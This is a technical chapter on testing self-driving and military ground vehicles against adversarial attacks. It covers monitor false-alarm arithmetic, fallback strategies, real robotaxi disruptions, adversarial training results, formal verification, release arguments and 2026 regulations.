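### Thirty-six alarms an hour

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of checks on ordinary scenes give a false alarm, the vehicle gets 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If attacks occur once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle gets 36,000 false alarms for each attack.

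Even *AD²*'s perfect result is compatible with a rate like this. Its test produced no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. If those samples were independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.17%. At ten checks a second, that could still mean up to about 60 false alarms an hour.

One solution is to act only after five alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 10¹⁵ checks. But five checks take about half a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres before it begins to brake.

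False alarms aren't independent, though. Low sun may trigger the monitor for several seconds. If the 36 alarms come in three bursts of 12, the five-in-a-row rule still leaves three unnecessary fallbacks an hour. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would then have 120,000 unnecessary fallbacks a day.

The delay can also be longer than half a second. If the monitor detects an attacked input 80% of the time, independently at each check, it takes about ten checks on average to get five alarms in a row, and the car travels about 31 metres in that time.

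An intermittent attack, such as one that affects every fourth check, can avoid the rule completely because it never triggers two alarms in a row. Blurring every fourth frame was still enough to cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 18. A rule that reacts to any five alarms in 20 checks would catch this attack, but only 1.6 seconds after the first alarm, by which time the vehicle would have travelled another 48 metres.

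A graded response avoids some of this trade-off. The car could ease off the accelerator at the first alarm, brake gently if more follow, and stop only if they persist. Passengers might tolerate slowing slightly 36 times an hour, but not stopping that often.

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than asking for a "robust" detector. Testers should convert both rates into unnecessary fallbacks per hour and metres travelled before the vehicle responds, so that an operator can judge them.

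### When the adversary knows about the monitor

An adversary can attack the monitor as well as the driving model. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which attackers altered inputs unlike the training data until a detector accepted them. A monitor that shares the driving model's internal features is especially vulnerable, because one change to the input can affect both.

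*AD²* assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. It argues that evading the detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disrupt. This is plausible for sound and electromagnetic attacks but much less so for ghost objects, where the attacker already controls individual pixels.

Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that detecting an attack is much easier than building a model that resists it, provided the rest of the system can respond. In their "Taboo Trap", developers train a network to avoid a secret set of internal values and treat the appearance of those values as an alarm. Different copies of the network can have different secrets, so an attack that evades one copy may set off the alarm in another. An army that lost a vehicle would then reveal only one secret, but training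 and testing many versions would be expensive.

Testers should assume that the adversary knows the monitor's design and threshold. They should give the red team both and ask it to make the vehicle fail without an alarm and, as a separate task, to cause an alarm in a harmless scene. Causing a false alarm is often easier, and it lets the adversary decide when and where the vehicle goes into fallback.

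### Four fallbacks and their weaknesses

| Fallback | Main benefit | What an adversary could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance | A delay, or a collision from behind |
| Switch to a simpler verified controller | Relies less on the suspect network | A predictable vehicle that copes badly with obstacles |
| Stop | Removes the danger from the vehicle's own movement | A blocked road or trapped passengers |
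| Call a person | Adds human judgement | A long wait, by overloading or jamming the connection |

Slowing down is a good first response because it reduces the stopping distance. For the car in the earlier braking example, the distance falls from 26 metres at 15 metres per second to 13 metres at 10 metres per second. Slowing down is also easy to undo after a false alarm. On a motorway, however, an adversary could repeatedly make the car slow down in front of a lorry.

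A simpler controller might only keep to its lane at low speed and brake for anything ahead. In one design that Hodge and colleagues review, software calculates which positions the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and hands control to a safety controller if any are dangerous. Engineers can prove more about such a controller than about a large network, but the proof holds only if the controller receives correct measurements.

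Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the model's actions, and *AD²* credits this controller with Interfuser's smaller losses under attack. But the controller uses the network's own map of nearby objects, and Interfuser completed only 9% of the route when every frame was blurred. A backup controller needs its own source of measurements, as does the geometry check suggested for planners that score paths. Interfuser's caution was also a drawback without any attack, when slow driving and needless stops made it run out of time after 74% of the route.

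### Cones, crowds and a power cut

Stopping is the usual fallback for a robotaxi. Anderson and Shumailov report that some countries require self-driving vehicles to have a "safety kernel" that slows the vehicle and stops it in its lane if the software becomes confused. They also warn that an adversary could block a nation's streets with immobilised robotaxis in a time of tension.

In 2023, protesters from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars stood still until someone removed the cones. The group did this dozens of times over a few months, according to MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023). Neither company explained to reporters why the cones stopped the cars. Waymo told Stumpf that the group misunderstood how its vehicles operate, and called the protest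 vandalism (*Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, 2023).

Protesters stopped autonomous vehicles by placing cones on their bonnets. It's unclear whether a monitor for unfamiliar inputs caused these stops or whether the software treated the cone as an obstacle. A cone is a familiar object, but the vehicle's own bonnet is an unfamiliar place for one.

Traffic cones still work against robotaxis. In July 2025 a man allegedly dived onto a Waymo's bonnet in San Francisco and put a cone on its sensors, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. In Denver, a Waymo investigator counted about 30 incidents in which one man put cones in front of the company's vehicles and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he stops his own car in front of the robotaxi,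 surrounds it with cones and sometimes leaves it blocked in. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* says the incidents began in September 2026, when Waymo launched there. Prosecutors saw no crime because there was no damage, so an operator can't count on the law to deter such attacks.

Stopping can also endanger the people inside. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* reports that in January 2026 a man kept a Waymo in San Francisco stationary by staying close to it, and for six minutes he punched its windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. The car drove off only when a crowd distracted him and he moved away. Letting a car push past people would be more dangerous, but the car could perhaps have reversed slowly if the road behind was clear.

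Calling a person works well for a single vehicle but badly when hundreds need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's vehicles drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They can treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

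A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour together, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles normally sends 500 requests an hour. If each vehicle suddenly needs help three times an hour, the fleet sends 3,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After 30 minutes, 900 vehicles are waiting, and the last one faces a 45-minute wait.

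More operators would help with only part of the problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Robotaxi expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. Engineer Missy Cummings argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

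Nobody attacked the robotaxis that day, but an adversary could try to cause the same overload by staging confusing scenes at several busy junctions at once, even if each car handled its own scene safely. Tests of remote assistance should therefore include many simultaneous requests. Remote staff also can't rescue a car at speed, when even a driver on board may react too late, so the car has to reach a safe state by itself before it requests help.

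### Stopping on a street and stopping under fire

Stopping is often the safest choice for a road vehicle because other drivers are usually trying not to hit it. The vehicle still has to choose where to stop, because stopping on a level crossing, in a fast lane or at the entrance to a fire station may be worse than driving slowly for another 50 metres.

One fixed fallback can't suit every location. For a vehicle under fire, stopping may be more dangerous than driving on. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an alarm is genuine, and that driving on through a genuine attack would wreck the vehicle half the time. Driving on then carries a 5% risk. If stopping on a quiet street carries a 0.1% risk of a serious collision, the vehicle should stop. If stopping on open ground within sight of the enemy carries a 20% risk, it should keep moving, but if it can reach a solid wall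 where the risk is only 1%, it should stop there.

Alarms would also be more frequent in battle. Bagchi and colleagues describe a military rescue in a city where buildings collapse, barriers appear and radio links fail. Much of what the vehicle senses there would be unfamiliar, so a monitor set for a peacetime training ground might sound almost continuously. Raising its alarm threshold would reduce alarms but make real attacks easier to miss.

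As a fallback, the vehicle could reverse along its own tracks, because it has just crossed that ground and recorded its shape. Reversing relies less on the learned software than finding a new route does, but an enemy who expects it could block the way back. If the vehicle waits for an operator instead, it needs a time limit and a planned next action in case of jamming.

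## Retraining, retesting and the decision to deploy

Retraining makes sense for a failure found in testing when the input contains enough information for the right decision but the policy makes the wrong one. The simulated car, for example, accelerated towards a braking lead car even though its measurements were correct throughout. Retraining can't help a stereo camera tell identical stripes apart. Other failures can be avoided without retraining, as when an operator keeps robotaxis out of floods by taking them off the road in heavy rain.

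### Training as a two-player game

Ordinary training reduces the average error on recorded inputs. Adversarial training adds an opponent who alters each input before the policy acts on it:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in B: L(π_θ(x + δ), a) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, x is an input, a is the right action, L is the size of the error, E is the average over the training inputs, and B is the set of changes the opponent may make. The opponent picks the change δ that causes the largest error, and training then adjusts θ to reduce that error. Suppose one policy has an average error of 1 on unaltered inputs and 9 under the worst changes, while another has errors of 2 and 4. Ordinary training would favour the first policy, and adversarial training would favour the second. The calculation excludes changes outside B, so developers should base B on the description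 of the adversary.

The opponent in driving usually tries to minimise the policy's total reward over a whole drive. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is the wrong goal for it. Their policy earns v/v_max at each step, where v is the car's speed and v_max its maximum, and loses 1 for a collision. With a maximum of 15 metres per second, a 30-step drive at 13 metres per second earns 26. A crash that ends the drive at step 15 reduces the total to 12, while standing still throughout reduces it to 0. The usual opponent therefore does better by stopping the car than by crashing it.

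The IGCARL training method rewards the opponent only for collisions. It also requires the driving policy to choose actions with a low collision risk when observations are unaltered, and to change its actions little when the opponent alters an observation. The first requirement guards against a side effect of training on altered observations, which is that the policy can start to respond badly to unaltered ones.

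This opponent is a good choice if crashes are the main worry, but the usual opponent better models an adversary who wants the vehicle to stop.

The researchers tested IGCARL on a left turn across traffic in the SUMO simulator, with 200 drives per test. The policy controlled only acceleration and braking. The table compares it with DARRL, an earlier adversarially trained method, and SAC, an ordinary one:

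| Largest change to each input number | Turns completed, IGCARL | Turns completed, DARRL | Turns completed, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 35.4% |
| 0.05 | 87.2% | 68.2% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 27.9% is relative. The difference between 87.2% and 68.2% is 19 percentage points.

IGCARL did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the higher limit allows every change that the lower one does. A perfect adversary could never do worse with more freedom against the same policy. Either the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit, or the adversary missed attacks available to it, in which case 87.2% is too high. Testers can check any search this way by confirming that a vehicle's failure rate doesn't fall when the adversary gets more freedom.

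### Practising on rare attacks

Several of the same researchers then built CARRL, which focuses on a few critical moments. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) let the opponent alter at most five observations in a drive of up to 30 steps. They argue that constant attacks make a policy needlessly cautious and leave it too little normal driving to learn from.

The drawback is that rare attacks produce few examples. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal moments separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. These are its collision rates on the same left turn, compared with SAC_Lag, which limits collision risk during training, and PPO, an ordinary method:

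| Largest change to each input number | Collisions, CARRL | Collisions, SAC_Lag | Collisions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 90.0% |

CARRL's collision rate rises almost ninefold when the error limit increases from 0.05 to 0.07. A tester would have to convert these limits into metres and metres per second to judge whether a roadside attacker could cause such errors.

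CARRL also coped fairly well with an opponent that attacked at every step. It had 26.83% fewer collisions than a version trained on constant attacks but completed slightly fewer turns, so more drives must have ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn. Some of the added safety therefore came from not finishing, which would suit an adversary who only wants to cause a delay.

The comparisons with other methods deserve some caution. CARRL had an advantage because the tests used the same kind of opponent it had trained against. The results for other methods also vary between the two papers. Without an attack, DARRL completed 98.5% of turns in the IGCARL paper but only 81.7% in the CARRL paper, although the task was essentially the same.

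### What robustness costs

Adversarial training can make a vehicle worse at ordinary driving. Dong and colleagues trained a sign detector for a small unmanned ground vehicle, once normally and once adversarially. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most signs and raises few false detections. These are the scores on ordinary test images:

| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
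|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cycle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| One-way | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The average hides the worst result. A vehicle that often misses one-way signs could enter a street in the wrong direction without any attack.

To combine ordinary accuracy with robustness, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate

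probability of a wrong label = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is how often inputs from region i occur in use and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that region that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training cut this probability from 31.5% to 9.7% on a standard set of small photographs. For the ground vehicle, the researchers warn that the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in robustness. The cost therefore varies between tasks, and developers have to measure it on their own vehicle.

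The more recent driving studies show a loss of speed instead. Without an attack, CARRL and PPO both completed every turn, but CARRL averaged 11.0 metres per second, about 15% slower than PPO's 13.0. IGCARL was about 4% slower than the fastest method in its comparison.

CARRL's low speed probably doesn't fully explain why it crashes less, because at the 0.07 limit SAC_Lag drove at almost the same average speed and crashed much more often. An ordinary policy with a speed cap would be a better control.

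Comparing the retrained vehicle's speed with and without an attack can hide this slowdown. At the 0.03 limit, CARRL's speed under attack is 99% of its own normal speed, but only 84% of PPO's. DARPA's SABER score uses the same kind of ratio, so the defended vehicle would be scored as almost unaffected, even though the defence had already slowed it down. For a supply vehicle, that permanent delay may matter more than an occasional attack.

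Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose the old model misreads 1% of ordinary signs and 80% of attacked ones, while the retrained model misreads 3% and 20%. The retrained model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 3.2% of signs are under attack. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm, because the adversary picks a dangerous junction, the break-even point falls to about 0.03%.

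### Attacks that training never included

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a drone controller without using a learning opponent. It first trains a "teacher" network that receives the sensor readings and details of the attack, including which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. The teacher condenses these inputs into a short list of numbers, which the control policy uses to learn to fly. A "student" network then learns to produce the same numbers from the last 200 sensor readings alone, and only the student and the policy run in flight. Training still needs simulated attacks, but it took about half as many steps as training RARL, an adversarially trained alternative.

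Against attacks on single sensors, ARMOR completed 83–94% of simulated missions and RARL 78–92%, and neither crashed. The difference became much larger when the researchers trained both on attacks against one sensor and tested them on others:

| Attacked in training | Attacked in test | ARMOR: success / crashes | RARL: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Gyroscope | 60% / 0% | 0% / 60% |
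| Satellite positioning | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% / 10% | 0% / 75% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite positioning | 70% / 5% | 5% / 70% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite positioning and accelerometer | 55% / 8% | 5% / 80% |

ARMOR was weaker when two sensors were under attack, which Dash and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also counted a mission as a success if the drone finished within five metres of its goal, a margin wider than a traffic lane. The study covers one simulated drone, so it provides little evidence of how well ARMOR would work on a ground vehicle.

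RARL's results are the best evidence here for withholding some attacks from training. RARL completed 78% of missions under gyroscope attacks in the main comparison, but none when it had trained only on attacks against satellite positioning. A developer who tested only the attacks used in training would have missed this failure. Testers should withhold whole kinds of attack, such as every attack on one sensor, because a slightly larger version of a familiar attack is a much easier test.

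Withheld attacks stop being a fair test if developers keep using the results to choose between versions. Suppose 20 retrained versions all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each gets 50 test runs. The chance that at least one version fails no more than once is about 50%, and a developer who picks that version will report a failure rate of 2% or less. The final version needs to be tested on attacks that were not used to select it.

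It also needs a fresh search, for the same reason as the Go program KataGo needed new adversaries after each defence. The new search should get at least as many runs as the one that found the original failures, and it should look for needless stops as well as collisions. Retesting therefore has four parts:

| Test after retraining | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Replay of the old failures, with small changes | A repair that works only on the exact scene |
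| Withheld kinds of attack | A policy that has learned particular attacks |
| Fresh search against the final version | New weaknesses, including ones retraining created |
| Ordinary driving | Lost accuracy, slower driving or more needless stops |

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that a search might miss, because it covers every input in a stated set. Suppose a car brakes when the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ is positive, and the inputs are 0.7 and 0.2, so s is 0.8. If an adversary can change each input by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε × (2 + 3). With ε = 0.1, the score stays at 0.3 or above, so the car will brake whatever the adversary does. With ε = 0.2, the score could fall to −0.2, so braking is no longer guaranteed.

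Verification tools do a similar calculation for every layer of a network. The possible ranges often become too wide to prove anything, even if the network is safe, so a failed proof is not evidence of a weakness. Dong and colleagues tried one such tool on a test image for each of four small image classifiers, and it couldn't verify any of them. For three of the four, they used their own sampling method to estimate that fewer than one in 10¹⁸ nearby inputs would get the wrong label.

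Bloomfield and colleagues argue that proofs about small changes to individual inputs don't support a claim that the whole system is robust. In the IGCARL paper, for example, TD3 was the comparison method that reacted least to small changes in single observations, but it completed only 5% of turns against the trained opponent at the 0.05 limit.

There is also no formula for "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so engineers can't write down the property they would most like to prove. Bloomfield and colleagues consider some vision software intrinsically unverifiable for this reason, but they are more hopeful about planning. A following-distance rule, for instance, uses quantities that engineers can define. If a car needs a gap of 7.5 metres and its sensors may overstate the gap by one metre, it can keep a measured gap of 8.5 metres. Under the same assumptions about braking, the proof covers every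 attack that causes an error of up to one metre, but not an attack that causes an error of two metres.

Proofs can also help with the ordinary code around the model. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that faults in the software that prepares training data can affect what a model learns, and recommend formal methods for checking where the data came from and how software processed it.

### The release argument

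An argument for release should begin with a precise conclusion, such as "this software version is acceptably safe against these adversaries in these conditions". It then needs six premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are described | The declared domain, counts of training scenes and a list of missing combinations | The list omits something, such as a camera half a degree out of line |
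| The adversary is stated | A goal, knowledge, access, time, money and need for stealth, with a reason for each limit | Testers allow only subtle changes, although a prankster can be obvious |
| The search was adequate | Number of runs and restarts, planted faults found, and a fresh search on the final version | Testers reuse an adversary that the policy has already learned to beat |
| The monitor works | Detection and false alarm rates over whole drives, against someone who knows its threshold | Testers try only the attacks that the monitor trained on |
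| The fallback is safe | Closed-loop tests from the moment of the alarm, in different places and with many vehicles at once | Every stop counts as safe, even where the adversary wants one |
| Changes trigger retesting | A written list of triggers and a record of which tests each version passed | An update seems too small to matter |

The last premise is easy to neglect because it concerns events after release. A new city, a different camera supplier, a published attack or a captured vehicle should each trigger retesting. Changes that seem harmless should too, because gentler braking alone made one sign attack succeed in simulation. Not every trigger needs the full programme of tests, but someone should record why a smaller set is enough.

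The premises also depend on each other. Suppose the policy fails in 10% of attacks, the monitor catches 80% of those failures in time, and the fallback works in 90% of the cases the monitor catches. The vehicle fails in 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2.8% of attacks. But an adversary who knows the monitor will choose attacks that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses them all, the failure rate returns to 10%. A mistake about the adversary's knowledge can therefore undermine the evidence for the monitor, even if testers measured the 80% correctly.

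A weak premise doesn't always rule out release. If testers haven't tried the fallback on motorways, the operator can keep the vehicle off them. If the monitor performs badly at night, the vehicle can run by day. These limits should be part of the conclusion, so that nobody later uses the same argument to support night driving. If no practical limit covers the gap, as with a supply vehicle that has to cross open ground near an enemy, the operator should delay deployment.

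### The rules in late 2026

Several standards and regulations cover parts of this argument for civilian road vehicles:

| Document | Main question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Can the vehicle cause harm although nothing has broken, for example because its perception is limited? | Published in 2022; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Has the maker managed cybersecurity risks to the vehicle's electronics? | Published in 2021; voluntary on the same terms |
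| UN Regulation 155 | Does the maker have an approved system for managing cybersecurity? | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Could errors in AI software, including its training data, make the vehicle unsafe? | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full ISO standard |
| UL 4600 | Is there a complete, well-supported safety case for driving without a person? | First published in 2020; voluntary |
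| UN rules on automated driving | Has the maker shown that the system poses no unreasonable risk? | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |

Standards bodies revise their documents, so a tester should confirm the current edition before relying on a particular clause.

The UN rules come closest to requiring a full argument for release. They require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Sidley notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance instead of explicit performance figures. This approach can accommodate new kinds of attack, but much depends on how hard the assessor questions the manufacturer's evidence.

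Countries adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. Each country under the 1998 agreement also has to write the rules into its own law. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that this would take about a month. Makers and testers should therefore check the date for their country and agreement.

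China has drafted a mandatory national standard that adds uniform test scenarios, according to *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site 千龙网. The standard was awaiting approval in June. Uniform scenarios make vehicles easier to compare, but makers can train for scenarios they know in advance, so an assessor would still need some tests that makers haven't seen.

The cybersecurity rules are changing too. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers. In April 2026 Britain pointed out that this leaves a gap, because a robotaxi operator is a customer but can shut down the driving system remotely. Britain's concern, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), is that a cyberattack on the operator could send unauthorised requests to vehicles. A release argument that covers only the vehicle would not address this way of stopping a whole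 fleet.

### When safety and security each leave a scene to the other

Suppose someone places real traffic cones across a lane to lead robotaxis into a dead end. The sensors measure the cones correctly, and nobody has altered the software.

ISO 21448 seems to apply to the cone scene because it covers hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed. But it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so a safety team might pass the scene to the security team. Even if the safety team keeps it, the team may give it a low priority because cones rarely end up in that arrangement by accident.

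The security team works from ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155, which focus on protecting the vehicle's electronics, software and communications. The team may find no compromised component or false data and pass the scene back. A printed pattern on a sign is less clear, because the team could reasonably treat it as an attack on the perception software.

Neither standard prevents a maker from testing its vehicle against the cones, and a careful maker would. The UN rules give it a good reason to do so because, WAM reports, they require a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. If such a driver would recognise the dead end and turn round, the vehicle should do the same, whoever put the cones there.

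The simplest remedy is a shared list of staged scenes, with one person responsible for each entry. Each entry should record who could stage the scene, how often they could repeat it, and how human drivers and the vehicle handled it. For the traffic cone scene, the frequency should come from the description of the adversary, such as 40 attempts in an evening, rather than from how often roadworks produce the same layout.
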